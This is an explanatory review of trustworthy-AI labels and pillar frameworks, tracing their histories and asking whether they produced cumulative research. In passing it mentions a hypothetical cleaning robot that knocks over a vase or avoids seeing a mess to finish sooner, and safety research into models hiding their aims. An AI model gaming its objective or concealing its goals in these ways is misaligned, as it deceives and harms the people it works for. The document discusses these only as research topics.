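# Whether pillar frameworks and field rebrandings in trustworthy AI produced cumulative research

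## What would count as cumulative research?

Since about 2014, research on making artificial intelligence understandable, fair, safe and accountable has gone by a series of names, including explainable AI, responsible AI, trustworthy AI and AI safety. Each is an umbrella label that covers several lines of research. Governments, companies and researchers have often given such a label a pillar framework, which is a document or paper that divides the label into a short list of required properties, or pillars.

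The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an example of a pillar framework. It sets out voluntary steps that any organisation can take to manage the risk of harm from AI systems. Its umbrella label is "trustworthy AI", and its pillars are the characteristics that make a system trustworthy. A trustworthy system is valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed.

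A list like this could help research by showing people who study privacy or robustness where their work fits, and by giving regulators words to ask for it. That only works if researchers and regulators mean the same things by those words. Probasco, Toney and Curlee (2023) checked this in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* and found that researchers' usage broadly matched NIST's for most of its framework's terms. "Bias" was an exception. Among the 50 most cited AI papers of 2021 with that word in the title or abstract, nearly two-thirds used it in a technical sense, such as the "inductive bias" that lets a model generalise from examples, and the rest dealt with racial or gender bias. Companies add to the confusion. Amazon's definitions of explainability and interpretability, for example, are nearly the reverse of NIST's. Probasco and colleagues also observed that explainable AI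 had become a research area but trustworthy AI had not.

Doubts about whether this research is cumulative concern who works together as well as which terms they use. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that AI ethics researchers and AI safety researchers mostly coauthor papers within their own group, although both groups want to prevent harm from AI systems.

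### Progress in a field

In cumulative research, later work uses, tests and improves on earlier results, so that practitioners can show progress. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (Kuhn, 1962) gives the classic account of how a field becomes cumulative. Kuhn calls the everyday work of a mature science "normal science" and describes it as highly cumulative. Normal science rests on a paradigm, an accepted achievement that supplies model problems and solutions.

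One of his cases is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. One group thought attraction was basic and repulsion a side effect, another thought the two were equally basic, and a third thought electricity was a fluid that runs through conductors. All of them did experiments, and most read one another's work, but the schools kept going back over the fundamentals. Then several of the fluid theorists tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory explained the jar, and this did much to win the field over to it. Electricians could then stop arguing about first principles and do more precise and specialised work.

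Kuhn argues that before an agreement of this kind, progress is visible within each school but very hard to find across schools. The same could be true in AI, where research under each label could improve by its own standards while nobody can tell whether the field as a whole has progressed. Kuhn also says that new journals and societies have usually accompanied a first paradigm in the natural sciences, but he exempts fields such as medicine, technology and law, which exist to meet a social need. Research on trustworthy AI looks more like those fields, so a new conference is little evidence that the work is cumulative.

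*Life Science Research and Drug Discovery* summarises the sociologist Richard Whitley's theory that fields differ in how much researchers depend on one another and in how uncertain their tasks are. Researchers may depend on their peers' results and procedures, or on persuading those peers that their own work matters. Their tasks are more uncertain when their techniques are less reliable or their problems keep changing. According to *A diachronic study of historiography* (2018), Stephan Fuchs later used this theory to predict that communities with high dependence and low uncertainty specialise, while those with low dependence and high uncertainty fragment. A shared name does not change dependence or uncertainty by itself. It would raise dependence if it led researchers to reuse one another's datasets, but not if it only appeared in the introductions of their papers.

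Pfeffer (1993) argues in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science* that consensus is necessary for systematic advance, though clearly not sufficient. In the evidence he reviews, fields with more consensus communicate more efficiently and teach longer chains of prerequisite courses. The history of AI in Koch and Peterson (2024), *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, complicates this claim. In their account, the field spent decades in unproductive quarrels between rival camps, lost much of its funding in the 1980s, and recovered after the US government steered it towards benchmarks. Researchers who disagreed about the nature of intelligence could still compare accuracy scores. So a field can show progress without a common theory, provided that it agrees on what to measure. Such agreement is less obviously possible for fairness or transparency than it was for accuracy.

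### Five tests

Evidence about the labels comes in many forms. These five tests put it on a common footing.

| Test | Consolidation | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Stable problem definitions | Papers written years apart attack a problem in the same terms | Each paper or framework redefines the problem before it starts |
| Shared benchmarks | Rival methods report scores on the same task and data | Each group builds its own test, and nobody can rank the methods |
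| Strong baselines | A new method has to beat the best earlier one over repeated runs | New methods face weak rivals, or none |
| Citation across labels | Work under one label uses results from another | Groups ignore or rediscover one another's results |
| Use outside research | Laws, standards and products adopt particular methods or measures | Institutions borrow the vocabulary, or write lists of their own |

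Most of the other tests depend on papers defining the problem the same way. If "explanation" means a faithful account of a model's computation in one paper and an account that satisfies the user in another, a better score in the second paper is not an improvement on the first. Definitions can change for good reasons, such as when a result exposes a flaw in the old one, but a change that no result prompted is worrying.

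A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that researchers can use to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides a typical benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that defines what the model must predict, a standard dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a famous early benchmark, the problem is to recognise handwritten digits and the metric is accuracy on the evaluation images. Shared benchmarks can also narrow a field. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), drawing on Koch and Peterson, describes how several families of methods faded after the deep learning boom of about 2014, partly because the prevailing tests suited deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale. Research on a pillar such as fairness could narrow in the same way if researchers came to use one convenient score to measure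 all of it.

Scores also mean little without a strong baseline, the earlier or simpler method that a new one must beat. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, lists eight common failings in how researchers evaluate new methods, and criticises reporting a few scores from a single training run. Suppose a new method scores 81% and an old one 80%, with one run each. If a different random starting point can move either score by two points, the comparison doesn't show which method is better. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas above leaderboard gains, cites evidence that such variation can be much larger than reported improvements and that the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method.

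Citation across labels also needs a baseline, because papers in every field draw on their own field's literature. *A bird's-eye view of scientific trading* (2012) reports an average self-citation ratio of 0.23 across 221 fields in 2009, with education research reaching 0.43. Frequent citation among papers under one label is therefore normal. Kuhn's electricians read each other's work and still failed to build a common subject, so a citation should count as evidence of cumulative research only if the citing paper uses the cited result.

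Whether a method is used outside research is the loosest of the tests, because a regulator can adopt a method that later research discredits, and sound results can go unused for years. Outside demand can also change the research itself. Koch and Peterson contrast the slow judgement of peers, who weigh novelty, robustness, cost and much else, with formal metrics, which funders and users prefer because they are quick to read. Adoption can show that a method is useful or just that it is convenient, since a method could enter compliance manuals without ever having beaten a simple alternative. Only results on benchmarks and against baselines can help to tell which.

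### Counting words, citations and co-authors

The easiest way to measure a field is to count papers with certain keywords in the title or abstract. Probasco and colleagues searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms, nearly all of them from NIST's framework. They left out "valid" and "accurate" because almost all AI research aims for both. The search returned 322,209 papers, or 14% of the total. They stress that this is a count of words, not topics. When they read the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term, about half of those with "safety" were about using AI to make something else safer, for example by detecting safety helmets. About a third of the "reliability" papers had the same problem. Keyword counts also miss relevant papers that use other words.

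Citation clusters deal with part of this problem. A research cluster is a group of papers that cite one another more than they cite other papers. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) searched a map of more than 120,000 clusters and found 18 in which at least 25% of papers used one of the 13 terms. The 18 included clusters on adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to fool a model, and on federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without pooling their data, though neither name contains any of the terms. The clusters also helped to separate specialties from common words. "Reliability" appeared in 15,103 clusters and "fairness" in 958, yet each was the leading term in at least one of the 18.

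A cluster doesn't show why one paper cites another, which may be to credit a borrowed method, to acknowledge a rival or as a courtesy. The 25% cut-off also excludes any cluster whose papers address the relevant problem without using the expected terms.

Co-authorship homophily is the share of co-authorships that are between members of the same group. Roytburg and Miller prefer it to citation data, which they consider a noisy signal of influence, because writing a paper together is direct evidence of collaboration.

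Homophily, the share of co-authorships that join people from the same group, suggests separation only when it exceeds what chance would produce. If 8 of 10 co-authorships among researchers from two groups join people from the same group, homophily is 80%. When the groups hold 60% and 40% of the researchers, random pairing would match two members of the larger group 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and two members of the smaller group 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), for a total of 52%. The evidence of separation is the gap between 52% and 80%. If the groups held 90% and 10%, chance would yield 82%, so 80% would be no sign of separation. The sample size also matters. With only 10 co-authorships and a 52% chance of a match each time, eight or more matches would occur in about 7% of trials.

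In real networks, some authors have hundreds of collaborators and others have two, so researchers compare the observed figure with null models, which are randomised versions of the same network. Roytburg and Miller use one that shuffles the group labels among authors but keeps the links fixed, and another that rewires the links but keeps each author's number of links the same. The choice of null model can change the result. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of computer scientists, compared co-authorship with random mixing and found strong homophily by race among the largest groups. It did not find the homophily among men that some earlier studies had reported, and it gives better control for network structure as one possible reason.

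Homophily doesn't measure what researchers read, so it can miss a safety researcher who uses a method from fairness research without ever meeting its inventor. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measure social and institutional separation, which does not necessarily mean that the fields share no ideas. Their author network also excludes everyone with only one paper in the dataset, which reduced it from 20,690 authors to 4,564. They sort papers into safety and ethics by matching keywords, so their analysis shares some of the weaknesses of word counts.

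Someone has to rerun the experiments or audit the papers to find out whether a new method beat an old one, because none of these measures can show that.

### Growth and variety

A rising number of papers does not by itself show progress. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that deep learning and AI have outgrown total scientific output since 2015 in all four of the broad domains it covers, so the number of papers using almost any phrase attached to AI would have risen steeply. Probasco and colleagues found that papers with trustworthy AI keywords grew faster than AI papers overall, especially after 2016, but that only shows that more people were writing. Kuhn uses the word "morass" for what the natural histories of the seventeenth century produced by piling up facts about heat, colour and wind, some of them revealing and some that nobody can now confirm.

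Using different vocabularies isn't evidence of failure either. Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the kinetic theory of gases, while the physicist said no, because it shows no molecular spectrum. Each answer suited the problems of its field, and imposing a single definition would not have helped either field.

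Too much agreement can slow a field down. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues that scientists apply an agreed method first to the cases it suits best, so returns fall as those cases run out, and that research choices grow more conservative. *An epistemology for democratic citizen science* argues more broadly against uniformity, on the grounds that more than one theory can always account for the same observations.

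It is hard to tell whether two terms refer to the same problem or to different ones. Roytburg and Miller point out that "transparency" in ethics research and "interpretability" in safety research both respond to the opacity of models. If the two groups want the same thing, each should be able to use the other's results, and ignoring them wastes effort. But one group may want an explanation that a rejected loan applicant can contest, while the other may want to find out whether a model is hiding its aims, in which case it is better to keep both terms.

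## Where did the labels come from?

The labels came from several separate groups. US military researchers promoted "explainable AI", a machine learning workshop introduced "FAT", and companies and governments spread "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". People worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, were among the first to write about "friendly AI" and alignment. Some of these labels came with new problems or new people, while others were applied to existing work.

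| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Eliezer Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2004 | A US Army training game has an "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature |
| 2014 | The first FAT/ML workshop takes place, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes an agenda for "aligning" superintelligence |
| 2016 | DARPA, the US military's research agency, calls for XAI proposals, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appears |
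| 2018 | The first FAT* conference takes place |
| 2019 | An EU expert group publishes guidelines for trustworthy AI |
| 2020 | FAT* becomes FAccT |
| 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework |
| 2025 | The UK and US governments drop "safety" from the names of their AI institutes, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI holds its first conference |

### Explainable AI

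*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) contains an early use of the name "explainable AI" (XAI). It describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game for training US Army infantry commanders. The player gives orders to about 120 simulated soldiers, and the AI breaks each order into smaller tasks, such as securing a building's perimeter and clearing it room by room. Trainees could feel that their orders had no effect, or blame the AI for their own mistakes. The XAI feature let them replay a mission, click on a soldier and ask about the platoon's behaviour.

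Researchers were adding explanations to AI systems long before the name "explainable artificial intelligence" appeared. Van Lent and colleagues credit earlier work on medical expert systems such as Mycin, from the 1970s, whose developers added explanations because doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis without them. They also cite a system called the Explainable Expert System, so the word "explainable" was already in use. Van Lent's group used the new name again in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring* (Lane, Core and colleagues), but few others took it up. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found one work in each of 2004, 2005 and 2006, then nothing until 2017.

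DARPA revived the name on 10 August 2016 with a call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The call cites early work by van Lent and colleagues but applies the name to machine learning. Older systems could show their steps because they reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read. Machine learning models build their own internal representations, which are much harder to follow. DARPA wanted new learning techniques, better interfaces for presenting explanations, and a psychological account of what makes an explanation effective. It excluded research that would mainly bring incremental improvements.

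Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that the agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI systems through effective explanations, and because the programme drew on the psychology of explanation. Work began in May 2017, with 11 teams building systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. That November, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress report by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), showed more than a dozen press headlines about the programme and about opaque AI.

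Between 2004 and 2016, the technology, the methods and most of the people changed, while the basic problem and the military sponsorship stayed the same. Research on explaining machine learning was already under way before DARPA's programme. DARPA's call cites 2014 work on visualising the layers of neural networks, 2015 rule-based models that people can read directly, and a 2016 method that explains any model by observing its inputs and outputs. The programme grouped this work under one heading and added user studies.

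Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's counts then rise from 2 works in 2017 to 22 in 2018 and 1,963 in 2024. The timing suggests that DARPA made the name popular, but DARPA's influence can't be the whole explanation for the growth. "Interpretable machine learning", which uses one of the adjectives DARPA didn't choose, also grew, from 4 works in 2014 to 960 in 2024. Deep learning was spreading quickly in those years, and demand for explanations would probably have grown under any name.

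### From FAT to FAccT

Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The workshop's abstract describes it as a response to a review of big data that President Obama had ordered that year. According to the review, automated decisions could discriminate even when nobody intended it, and preventing this required more technical expertise. The organisers turned these worries into questions for machine learning researchers, such as which formal properties would make a classifier fair and how to test whether an existing classifier complies with a policy.

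The workshop also gathered people who had rarely worked together on these questions. In mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), an attendee who had set out to study them in 2011, knowing of nobody else who did, was delighted to find lawyers, computer scientists and policy people exchanging ideas. One person's impression is weak evidence about a whole field, but this one fits the workshop's stated aim of mapping the legal issues alongside the computer science.

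The first FAT* conference followed at New York University's law school in February 2018. According to a press release from ACM FAccT, as the conference is now called, it built on FAT/ML and on workshops about recommender systems, language processing and algorithmic transparency. The organisers expected over 450 attendees for 17 peer-reviewed papers and 6 tutorials. Their funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook Research. This looks like consolidation, since several small meetings now had a common venue with peer review. But FAT/ML (2018) still advertised a fifth edition of the older workshop, in Stockholm that July.

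The conference became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, in 2019 and took the name FAccT in 2020. ACM FAccT's *FAccT Conference By-Laws* (2023) date the new name to 25 January 2020, but the conference website puts it immediately after that year's meeting, which ran from 27 to 30 January according to Partnership on AI's *Join The Partnership at FAT* 2020* (2020). The stated reason for the change is "to support greater inclusion", and the website says the organisers chose the name after a year of consultation.

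The conference had already begun to broaden by then. In *Look out for the FAT*2020 CfP*, a message from a committee member, Ganesh (2019) described it as primarily a computer science and law conference that was now responding to critics in the social sciences and humanities. The message announced a new track for those disciplines and said that a new name was coming. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, describes another part of the programme, which aimed to open up discussion across disciplines. The first call for papers under the new name, ACM FAccT, included topics such as participatory design and technological change driven by activists. The renaming therefore looks like a public sign of a change in membership that was already under way.

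The research itself changed more slowly. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, analysed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated, although accountability became more common over time. They also surveyed people involved in the conference, some of whom wanted more standard terms and were uneasy about its ties to industry. Only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, so these complaints may not be typical. The conference added guidance on sponsorship to its by-laws in October 2023. Under the current by-laws, organisers should aim to take no more than 20% of sponsorship money from any one sponsor.

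### Responsible AI and trustworthy AI

"Responsible AI" is harder to trace to one event. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI*, place the earliest literature in about 2017 and describe the label as a move from ethical principles to practice. Their company examples are Microsoft's standard, which has six principles, and advice from the consultancy Accenture, which uses four pillars. They base their academic definition on the work of the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and add Microsoft's standard to it.

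They searched AI publications from 2015 onwards for words such as "fair", "safety", "privacy" and "security", and found 17,799 articles on what they call responsible AI. Their core group of articles that actually use the term has only 380. The larger set leans towards privacy and security, and more than half of it comes from China, the United States and India. The smaller set draws on several disciplines, and leading Western universities and technology companies are prominent in it. It seems that most of the people doing the work did not use the name "responsible AI", and that somebody else applied it to their research afterwards, with no change in their problems or methods.

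The term "responsible AI" may be catching on. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it, alongside generative AI, among the more specialised topics that became prominent in research on AI ethics and trust in 2023 and 2024. That doesn't show whether researchers using the term were doing anything new.

Governments did more to establish the label "trustworthy AI". The European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and the group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. In the United States, Congress told NIST to develop its AI Risk Management Framework, which the agency published in January 2023. Researchers had been working on fairness, privacy and robustness long before either document, so the label's contribution was an official list of such topics.

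Publications using the name appeared soon after the European guidelines. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports a notable increase from 2020 and connects it to interest from regulators such as the Commission. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found no Web of Science records for "trustworthy artificial intelligence" before 2020, 13 in 2020 and 76 in 2024. They searched for the full phrase, so they would have missed papers that use only "trustworthy AI". The same kind of search still found about 26 times as many records for explainable AI in 2024.

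A label can also stay the same while the research under it changes. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026) classified papers from six years of TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing. In 2021 five papers dealt with explainability and none with truthfulness. By 2026 there were 13 on each, though the workshop had kept its name. The growth in work on truthfulness followed the spread of large language models, which often state falsehoods fluently.

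### Friendly AI, safety and alignment

Yudkowsky's "friendly AI" was about designing the goals of a very powerful AI so that it would benefit people. He worked at a small non-profit, the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2014 it published a technical agenda called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was writing about "value alignment" around the same time. The central problem had changed little since 2001, but the new vocabulary was easier to use in academic computer science, and more academics joined in. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial.

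"AI safety" had a partly separate history. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued in 2011 that "AI safety engineering" was a better approach than trying to give machines ethics. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published in 2016, did more to connect the name to mainstream machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or avoid looking at a mess so it doesn't have to clean it up. Researchers could study such accidents in simple simulations without first settling whether superintelligence was likely. In this case, the problems and methods changed along with the name.

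The name "AI safety" also covered existing work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) finds that publications on AI safety have increased since 2016, but the prominent topics in its sample include adversarial attacks and adapting models to new kinds of data, which other researchers would call robustness. The authors assume that the growth came partly from the spread of deep learning.

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) tracks how the vocabulary on OpenAI's website changed. "Alignment" hardly appeared until 2019 and reached 57 mentions in 2022. "Safe" and "safety" peaked at nearly 700 mentions a year, while "ethics" never exceeded seven. As of July 2025, 52 research articles had the tag "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used the word "ethics" in the text. The company also rebranded existing work when it moved its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" from the category "Safety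 & Alignment" to "Safety".

Governments have changed names for more openly political reasons. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and weapons, and that the institute would not focus on bias or free speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented this as a break with burdensome regulation. Both governments used the new name to announce a change of priorities, which does not show that the institutes' methods had changed.

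The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris that same February, combined "safe" and "ethical" in its name while governments were separating security from questions of bias.

### Did each label replace the last?

In the available counts, most of the field's labels are growing together. This doesn't fit the common account that the field moved from explainability to fairness, then to responsible and trustworthy AI, and finally to safety, because the older labels should then shrink as the newer ones grow.

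| Label or topic | Earlier count | Recent count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 22 in 2018 | 1,963 in 2024 | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka |
| Interpretable machine learning | 4 in 2014 | 960 in 2024 | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka |
| Trustworthy AI | 13 in 2020 | 76 in 2024 | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka |
| AI ethics | 318 in 2020 | 1,213 in 2025 | Silva |
| AI safety | 34 in 2020 | 1,282 in 2025 | Silva |

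The last two rows come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, with the sharpest increase between 2023 (160 papers) and 2024 (580), and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Ethics papers almost quadrupled over the same period while the total number of accepted papers roughly tripled, so ethics did not lose share across the ten conferences as a whole. Its share did fall at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% by 2025, which suggests some displacement there.

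These figures are not comparable with the Web of Science figures, which count phrases rather than topics. Silva gave a language model definitions of safety and ethics and had it assign each paper to a single class from its title and abstract. The definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and there were far fewer such systems to study in 2020. Some of the growth therefore reflects the arrival of large language models as much as any change in researchers' interests. A broader definition that included robustness and explainability, like Roytburg and Miller's, would give a larger count.

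The same paper could count towards the growth of either AI safety or explainable AI. Interpretability is the largest topic among Silva's safety papers (761 of 2,182), while Kowalska and Kwaśnicka treat research on the inner workings of neural networks as part of explainable AI. A rise in "safety" papers may therefore not mean a rise in new research.

"Friendly AI" is the best candidate for a replaced label, since its originators switched to "alignment". FAT also became FAccT, but the same conference continued under the new acronym, and its accepted papers rose from 70 in 2020 to 206 in 2025.

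## What do the pillar frameworks list, and do they agree?

The frameworks largely list the same terms. Fairness, transparency, privacy and some form of robustness or safety recur, especially under the labels "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI". The frameworks agree much less on what each term covers, how to measure it, and what to do when two pillars conflict.

### The lists

Two of the lists are official. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, lists seven requirements, and NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, lists seven characteristics. ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, and the characteristics that matter depend on the system and the sector.

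Researchers have written lists too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2020), a survey of explanation methods, puts three properties at the core of responsible AI. *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective* (Liu et al., 2022) and *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li et al., 2023) use longer lists to organize their surveys of technical work. Two more lists, from safety research, are in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) and *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji et al., 2023). The second proposes four principles, with the acronym RICE. The newest list, in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan et al., 2026), covers language models, agents that act over many steps, and models that handle images or sound.

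| Framework | Label | Pillars |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | Trustworthy AI | Transparency; accountability; human agency and oversight; privacy and data governance; technical robustness and safety; societal and environmental well-being; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) | Responsible AI | Fairness; explainability; accountability |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) | Machine learning safety | Robustness; monitoring; alignment; systemic safety |
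| Liu and colleagues (2022) | Trustworthy AI | Safety and robustness; non-discrimination and fairness; explainability; privacy; accountability and auditability; environmental well-being |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Trustworthiness | No fixed list; defines terms such as accuracy, reliability, robustness, safety and transparency |
| NIST (2023) | Trustworthy AI | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness, including control of harmful bias |
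| Li and colleagues (2023) | Trustworthy AI | Robustness; generalisation; explainability; transparency; reproducibility; fairness; privacy preservation; accountability |
| Ji and colleagues (2023) | Alignment | Robustness; interpretability; controllability; ethicality |
| Raza and colleagues (2026) | Trustworthy AI | Capability; robustness; safety; fairness; transparency; governance; oversight; efficiency |

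All six lists under the labels responsible AI and trustworthy AI include fairness. Neither of the safety lists has a separate pillar for fairness or privacy, although "ethicality" could cover fairness. The safety lists focus more on keeping control of a system and noticing when it goes wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues list problems for researchers to solve, whereas the EU group lists requirements for a finished system, so their lists could differ even if the two groups agreed about everything.

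### Who writes the lists, and how

The EU's list came out of a negotiation. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes how the Commission picked 52 experts from 28 countries, including academics, company representatives, trade unionists and consumer advocates, and gave them nine months. Smuha coordinated the group, so the account is well informed but not neutral.

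The experts drew four principles from human rights law, especially the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They then derived the seven requirements from these principles. Of the official lists, this one comes closest to having a theory behind it. But the group's rules also called for adoption by consensus, and its members disagreed about a lot. In the last hour of their last meeting, they were still arguing about the risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could learn any intellectual task a person can. The computer scientists and ethicists even understood the word "bias" differently. All the members signed, though according to a note on the first page of the guidelines, not all of them agreed with every statement. Their consensus shows that 52 very different people could accept the list, but not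 that its seven requirements are the right ones.

More than 500 people commented on the December 2018 draft, and some complained that it blurred ethics and law in a way that might help companies avoid regulation. The group responded by splitting "lawful" and "ethical" into separate components of trustworthy AI.

NIST also consulted widely. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), it asked for information, held three workshops, and took comments on a concept paper and two drafts. The second draft reworked the list of characteristics, a change that a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), counts among the most significant in that draft.

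The list may change again. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST is now revising it because of this change in government policy rather than a research result. The instruction does not name the fairness pillar, but NIST's explanation of fairness refers to "equality and equity".

Academic authors usually build their lists from other people's papers. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen, 2024) searched 254 papers from 2020 and 2021 for a definition of responsible AI and found only five that set out what it consists of. All five included fairness, accountability and transparency. Beyond that they differed; one added "soundness", and another added dignity, solidarity and social good. A review like this can show which words are common in the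 literature, but it won't include a property that nobody has studied yet.

The frameworks have had little testing. The EU group wanted to try out its assessment list, a set of questions for checking a system against the seven requirements, on a few real uses before publishing it, but Smuha reports that there was no time. The European Commission then ran a pilot from June to December 2019, using a survey and interviews to ask organisations how to make the list more useful, and the group issued a revised list in July 2020. The pilot did not test whether AI systems that do well on the list cause less harm than those that do badly. Raza and colleagues also describe testing their framework in real deployments as an essential next step.

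### Following transparency and robustness through the lists

NIST distinguishes between transparency, explainability and interpretability. Transparency is about how much information people can get about a system and its outputs, explainability is about the mechanisms inside the system, and interpretability is about what an output means in context. NIST sums these up as answering "what happened", "how" and "why", respectively. By these definitions, publishing full documentation of a neural network that nobody can interpret helps with transparency but does less for explainability or interpretability.

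Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use "transparent" for a model that people can understand by itself, such as a small decision tree, so they would not apply the word to this network. The EU group uses "transparency" for a broader requirement that includes explainability, keeping records that make decisions traceable, and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Li and colleagues list transparency and explainability separately, while Göllner and colleagues found that authors often treat them as synonyms.

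Raza and colleagues extend transparency to include whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted. They measure this with expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

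A model's calibration is useful to know, but it has little to do with the other meanings of transparency. A perfectly calibrated model could still give no reasons for its answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss calibration, but under monitoring, so improving it would count as work on transparency in one framework and on monitoring in another.

Frameworks can share a definition of robustness and still classify the same work differently. NIST and Raza and colleagues both define robustness in the same words, borrowed from international standards, as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Adversarial attacks seem to be among those circumstances, and Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as a robustness problem. But NIST discusses them under security, and Raza and colleagues explicitly exclude them from robustness and score them under safety.

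Several other properties move around in the same way.

| Property | EU expert group | NIST | Raza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Safety |
| Reliable performance | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Robustness |
| Explanations of outputs | Transparency | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
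| Protection of personal data | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Safety |
| Human power to intervene | Human agency and oversight | Safe | Oversight |

The terms in the last row differ but mean much the same thing. The EU group lists "human agency and oversight", Ji and colleagues list "controllability", and Raza and colleagues list "oversight", which they define partly by a standard definition of controllability. NIST has no pillar for it, but under "safe" it recommends that people be able to shut a system down or modify it.

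A score for a single row of the table, such as "resistance to attack", means the same thing under any heading, so these differences matter mainly when someone reports a score for a whole pillar. For example, a language model that is easy to attack but otherwise dependable could do well on robustness in Raza and colleagues' framework and badly on the EU's "technical robustness and safety".

### How far the agreement goes

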